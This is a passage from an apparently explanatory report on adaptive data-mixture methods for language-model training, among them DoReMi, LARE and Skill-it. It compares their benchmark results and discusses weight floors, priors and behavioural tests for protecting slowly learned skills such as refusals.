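| 6 billion: Wikipedia | 3.546 | 3.997 | 3.699 |
| 6 billion: StackExchange | 3.402 | 3.788 | 3.243 |
| 30 billion: all domains | 3.584 | 3.562 | 3.429 |

With 30 billion tokens, both methods had a lower overall loss than the fixed mixture, but the learning rates differed between runs. The 6-billion-token runs used the same learning rate, so they are easier to compare. In those runs, DoReMi improved on web pages but did much worse on GitHub, Wikipedia and StackExchange. A shared plateau could have caused this, but the losses alone cannot confirm it.

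Both methods also scored higher on MMLU than the fixed mixture, but every score was between 25.2% and 26.1%, and random guessing gives 25%. DoReMi's full procedure took 1.79 times as much computing time as the fixed mixture because of its two extra models. ODM took only about 2% more than the fixed mixture.

The DataFlex-RL experiments were more careful, but they used reinforcement learning instead of pretraining. Liang and colleagues compared three adaptive mixtures with a fixed equal one on Qwen2.5-7B, and the table shows the gains they measured. All three adaptive mixtures use the rewards for correct answers, or quantities calculated from them, instead of the prediction loss.

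| Adaptive mixture | What it favors | Gain over fixed mixture | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gap | Domains with low rewards | +0.45 points | −0.09 to 1.00 |
| DUMP | Domains with a strong training signal or few samples | +0.61 points | −0.02 to 1.25 |
| Teacher-student | Domains whose rewards are changing | +0.16 points | −0.61 to 0.93 |

Each row compares 12 pairs of runs with matching random seeds. Every interval includes zero, but the intervals are also wide enough to include a gain of about one point from adaptive mixing, so they do not prove that the fixed mixture is just as good. On Llama-3.1-8B, all three adaptive mixtures averaged slightly lower than the fixed one.

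These results make a fixed mixture a reasonable default, especially since ADO beat the natural mixture by only half a point in its original test. A fixed mixture still wastes tokens on noisy domains, and it cannot help a domain whose share was too small from the start.

### Fixed data with adaptive loss coefficients

A method can adapt to the loss without changing how much of each domain the model sees. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, do this with Loss-Adaptive Reweighting under fixed Exposure (LARE). LARE keeps every domain's share of samples fixed and multiplies its loss by a coefficient,

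cᵢ = ℓᵢ^(−1/2) / Σⱼ πⱼ · ℓⱼ^(−1/2),

where ℓᵢ is a moving average of the domain's loss and πⱼ is domain j's share of the tokens that count toward the loss. The denominator keeps the average coefficient at 1. All coefficients stay at 1 during the first part of training, while the learning rate rises.

The square root comes from a simplified classification problem. Near the best solution, noise in the gradient grows roughly with the square root of the loss. Dividing by that square root makes the noise more similar across domains. Li and colleagues present this as motivation and do not claim it as an exact law for language models.

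In their largest experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 240 billion tokens: 210 billion of web text, 15 billion of mathematics and 15 billion of code.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | LARE |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 34.13% | 34.96% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 29.72% | 46.78% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 15.80% | 24.80% |
| HumanEval (code) | 17.68% | 24.39% |
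| MBPP (code) | 9.80% | 15.40% |

The average gain was 7.84 percentage points, with one run for each method. Much of it may come from giving mathematics and code more influence rather than from adapting their coefficients during training. In smaller runs on 30 billion tokens of web text and mathematics, fixing the mathematics coefficient at seven times that of web text gave 49.0% on GSM8K with one optimizer, compared with 39.8% for LARE. LARE scored about one point higher on MMLU.

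LARE works less well for a domain stuck at a high loss. The example of three loss curves shows why, assuming the domains have equal shares.

| Domain | Loss at step 40,000 | Coefficient | Loss at step 80,000 | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: already learned | 0.60 | 1.58 | 0.60 | 1.43 |
| B: noise | 3.00 | 0.71 | 3.00 | 0.64 |
| C: slowly learned skill | 3.00 | 0.71 | 1.40 | 0.93 |

Domain C keeps all its data during the plateau, but its errors have 29% less influence than in ordinary training. LARE gives C more influence only after C's loss has dropped. The reduction is limited: a loss five times as high lowers the coefficient only by a factor of about 2.2. LARE also doesn't keep cutting C's coefficient while its loss is flat, though the coefficient can drift down as other losses fall.

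The smaller coefficient could still matter near a threshold. Under the knapsack explanation, a domain with a 30% share and a coefficient of 0.71 would count as if its share were about 21%. Li and colleagues did not test this.

LARE might suit formulaic refusals better than ODM, because it gives them a larger coefficient when their average loss is low. But it applies the same coefficient to the few tokens that decide whether the model refuses and to the many that the model already predicts well. Li and colleagues did not evaluate safety and warn against reading their results as evidence of improved safety.

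### How much a weight floor provides

A 1% weight floor guarantees a domain at least 2.4 billion tokens in a run of 240 billion, but only 60 million in a run of 6 billion. If a skill needs 2 billion tokens from its domain, a constant 1% share provides them after 200 billion tokens of training.

A floor also protects skills the model has already learned. Li and colleagues trained a model on 3.75 billion tokens of mathematics and then on 26.25 billion tokens of web text. Its GSM8K score peaked at 18.5% and ended at 0.8%. When they mixed the same amounts of both throughout training, the final score was 27.7%.

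Floors take up more of training as the number of domains grows. With 22 domains, a 1% floor reserves 22% of training, and with 64 domains it reserves 64%. A small domain may also run out of new text. If it has 50 million tokens, a 1% share of the 240-billion-token run requires 48 passes through it.

A floor can fail completely if a model learns a skill only when its domain makes up at least a certain share of the mixture. If that threshold is 5%, a 1% floor uses 2.4 billion tokens without teaching the skill. A longer run may not help, as Gu and colleagues found with biographies.

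Raising the floor to 5% would solve the problem for one domain and would take 12 billion tokens. Developers could not do this for all 22 domains, because the floors would add up to 110%, so they would have to choose which skills to protect. They could also keep fewer distinct items in a domain, which helped in the same experiments.

### Priors, slower cuts and trial increases

ADO's prior does not help on a plateau, because ADO multiplies it by the signal. Adding the two would give better protection. If, for example, half of a domain's share came from the prior and half from the adaptive method, a domain with a 5% prior would never fall below 2.5%. Unlike a single floor for all domains, this would let developers give more protection to the skills they value most.

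Another safeguard is to limit how quickly a domain's share can fall. This gives a skill more time to appear before its domain loses most of its data. ADO's long average already does this for late plateaus.

A third option is to raise the share of a cut domain at scheduled times and see whether the model now learns from it. This could correct an earlier mistake, and it might briefly lift the domain's share above its threshold. The 2.4 billion tokens that a 1% floor would give the domain could instead make up 10% of the mixture for 24 billion tokens of training.

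The next table adds these safeguards to the earlier feedback example, in which the method halves a domain's 5% share every 10 billion tokens and the skill needs 2 billion tokens from that domain. The last column shows how many tokens from the domain a 240-billion-token run uses if the domain turns out to be noise.

| Rule | Training before the skill appears | Tokens used on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 5% share | 40 billion | 12.0 billion |
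| Halving, no safeguard | Never | 1.0 billion |
| Halving, with a 1% floor | 143 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Half from a 5% prior, half from the halving rule | 60 billion | 6.5 billion |
| Cuts of at most 10% instead of half | 49 billion | 4.6 billion |
| Halving to a 1% floor, then 10% for the last 2 billion of every 20 billion tokens | 90 billion | 4.8 billion |

In this example, slower cuts protect the skill with fairly small drawbacks, but whether they work depends on how much data the skill needs. If it needed 5 billion tokens, slower cuts would never supply enough, since their total approaches 5 billion without reaching it. The prior would supply enough after 180 billion tokens. Limiting each cut to 25% would not supply enough data even for the original skill.

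The calculation assumes that only the total number of tokens matters. In that case, trial increases have no advantage over a steady share of 1.9%, which provides the same number of tokens over each cycle. Trial increases are worthwhile only if concentrated exposure helps or if their results change later shares.

Aioli's test phases are the closest tested example of a trial increase. They improved the average loss, but Chen and colleagues did not use them to restart learning in a domain whose loss had plateaued. The phases are probably too short for that, so a flat loss after a short trial should not count as a reason for a further cut. Developers could also run a longer trial on a copy of the model, which would leave the main run unchanged. A trial of 2 billion tokens would add about 0.8% to the compute used by a 240-billion-token run.

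The added prior, the explicit limit on cuts and the rescue trials are proposals that still need testing on a slowly learned skill.

### Finer domains and prerequisite skills

Floors and priors apply to a whole domain, so they do not help much if the text for a skill is a small part of a large domain. Developers can make that text a separate domain with its own loss and share of the mixture. The skill's loss is then no longer hidden in the average for a large domain, but there is less text for measuring each loss, and floors reserve more of the mixture in total. The split also makes ADO more likely to cut the skill's text.

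The division has to reflect how models learn. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines a skill as a behavior that improves when a model trains on a particular set of text. It connects skills in a graph, where an arrow leads from one skill, the prerequisite, to another if training on both teaches the second with no more data in total than training on the second alone.

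One example is asking questions in Spanish, which makes up only 0.2% of Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks. Chen and colleagues trained one model on this task alone and another on equal parts of four tasks: asking and answering questions in Spanish and in English. After the same number of steps, the second model had a 4.1% lower loss on asking questions in Spanish, despite training on only a quarter as much text for that task.

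Other divisions were less useful. When Chen and colleagues grouped Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, by type of instruction, training on almost any group helped the model learn the others. Sampling equally from these groups hardly improved on random sampling. In a collection of legal texts, training on one source almost never helped the model learn another, so there were few prerequisites to use.

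The Skill-it algorithm uses the graph to set the mixture. In the form given in the *Aioli* paper, it multiplies the share of domain j by

exp(η · Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ Lᵢ),

where η is a step size, Lᵢ is the current loss on skill i, and Aᵢⱼ is the fraction by which training only on domain j lowered that loss in an earlier run. A skill with a high loss therefore raises the shares of all the domains that helped it in the earlier runs, even if its loss is flat now.

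This suits a plateau that ends once the model has learned a prerequisite. Suppose a target skill has a loss of 3.0 and its prerequisite has a loss of 1.0. Training on the prerequisite lowered the target's loss by 30% and its own by 50%, while training on the target lowered only its own loss, by 10%. With η = 1, the exponent is 1.4 for the prerequisite's domain and 0.3 for the target's, so the prerequisite's share of the mixture grows.

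The graph does not change during training, so the prerequisite's exponent is still 1.0 after its loss falls to 0.2. The target keeps losing share even though the model is now ready to learn it. A floor on the target's share would limit this loss. Skill-it also fails if the earlier runs end before the plateau does, because the graph then has no record of what helps.

One experiment tested Skill-it on LEGO, an artificial reasoning task in which the model reads a list of clauses that set one variable equal to another or to its opposite, then works out the value of one variable. Variables further along the chain take more reasoning steps. A 125-million-parameter model scored about 36 percentage points higher with Skill-it than with random sampling. This is good evidence that Skill-it helps on tasks with clear prerequisites, but ordinary text rarely has such an obvious order.

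The main drawback is that building the graph takes one extra training run per domain. Finding the skills automatically is also difficult. When Chen and colleagues grouped LEGO examples by the similarity of their text representations, they recovered at most 39% of the skill labels. Grouping them by their loss curves in ten training runs recovered 61%. Loss curves may therefore help locate examples that share a plateau, even when a single average loss is misleading.

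### Monitoring behavior and internal measures

Developers can also use behavioral tests to check whether a model has a skill, instead of inferring it from the loss. These tests give earlier warning when the skill depends on only a few tokens, as with formulaic refusals, because those tokens have little effect on the average loss.

The loss is informative earlier, when the model is still far from completing the task. Li and colleagues compared LARE with ordinary training at three model sizes.

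| Parameters | Reduction in mathematics loss | GSM8K, ordinary training | GSM8K, LARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 5.70% | 2.73% | 1.67% |
| 350 million | 6.73% | 3.18% | 5.08% |
| 774 million | 6.55% | 11.37% | 18.73% |

LARE lowered the mathematics loss by a similar amount at every model size, but test scores improved only in the two larger models. A developer watching only the smallest model's GSM8K score would have missed the improvement in its loss. Model size and training length changed together, so the results do not show which mattered.

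A test can also measure partial progress by using the probability of the correct answer, as Olmix does. For multiple-choice questions, Held and colleagues divide this probability by the total probability of all the options, which removes improvements that come only from greater familiarity with the style of the answers. If the correct answer's share of that total rises from 25% to 30%, its loss falls from 1.39 to 1.20, even if the model still chooses a wrong option.

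Internal measures can give the earliest sign of progress because they may change during the plateau, as the weights did in sparse parity and the attention patterns did in the experiments on facts. But they usually require knowing the mechanism or training more models. Using them to set a mixture remains a proposal, since none of those studies did so.

Behavioral tests usually take little compute compared with pretraining. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, and Li and colleagues allowed up to 256 tokens per answer. Running it every 5 billion tokens in a 240-billion-token run would generate at most about 16 million tokens. Tests of refusal take more compute because a pretrained model does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers would first need to give a copy of each checkpoint brief safety training, and perhaps then fine-tune it on a harmless task to see whether the refusals last.

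The tests must also cover every skill that developers want to protect. Liang and colleagues ranked nine reinforcement learning methods on six benchmarks that included no logic tests, and this ranking had a weak negative correlation (−0.33) with the ranking on all 12 benchmarks. If the test scores also control the mixture, developers need a separate set of questions to check that the skill itself has improved.
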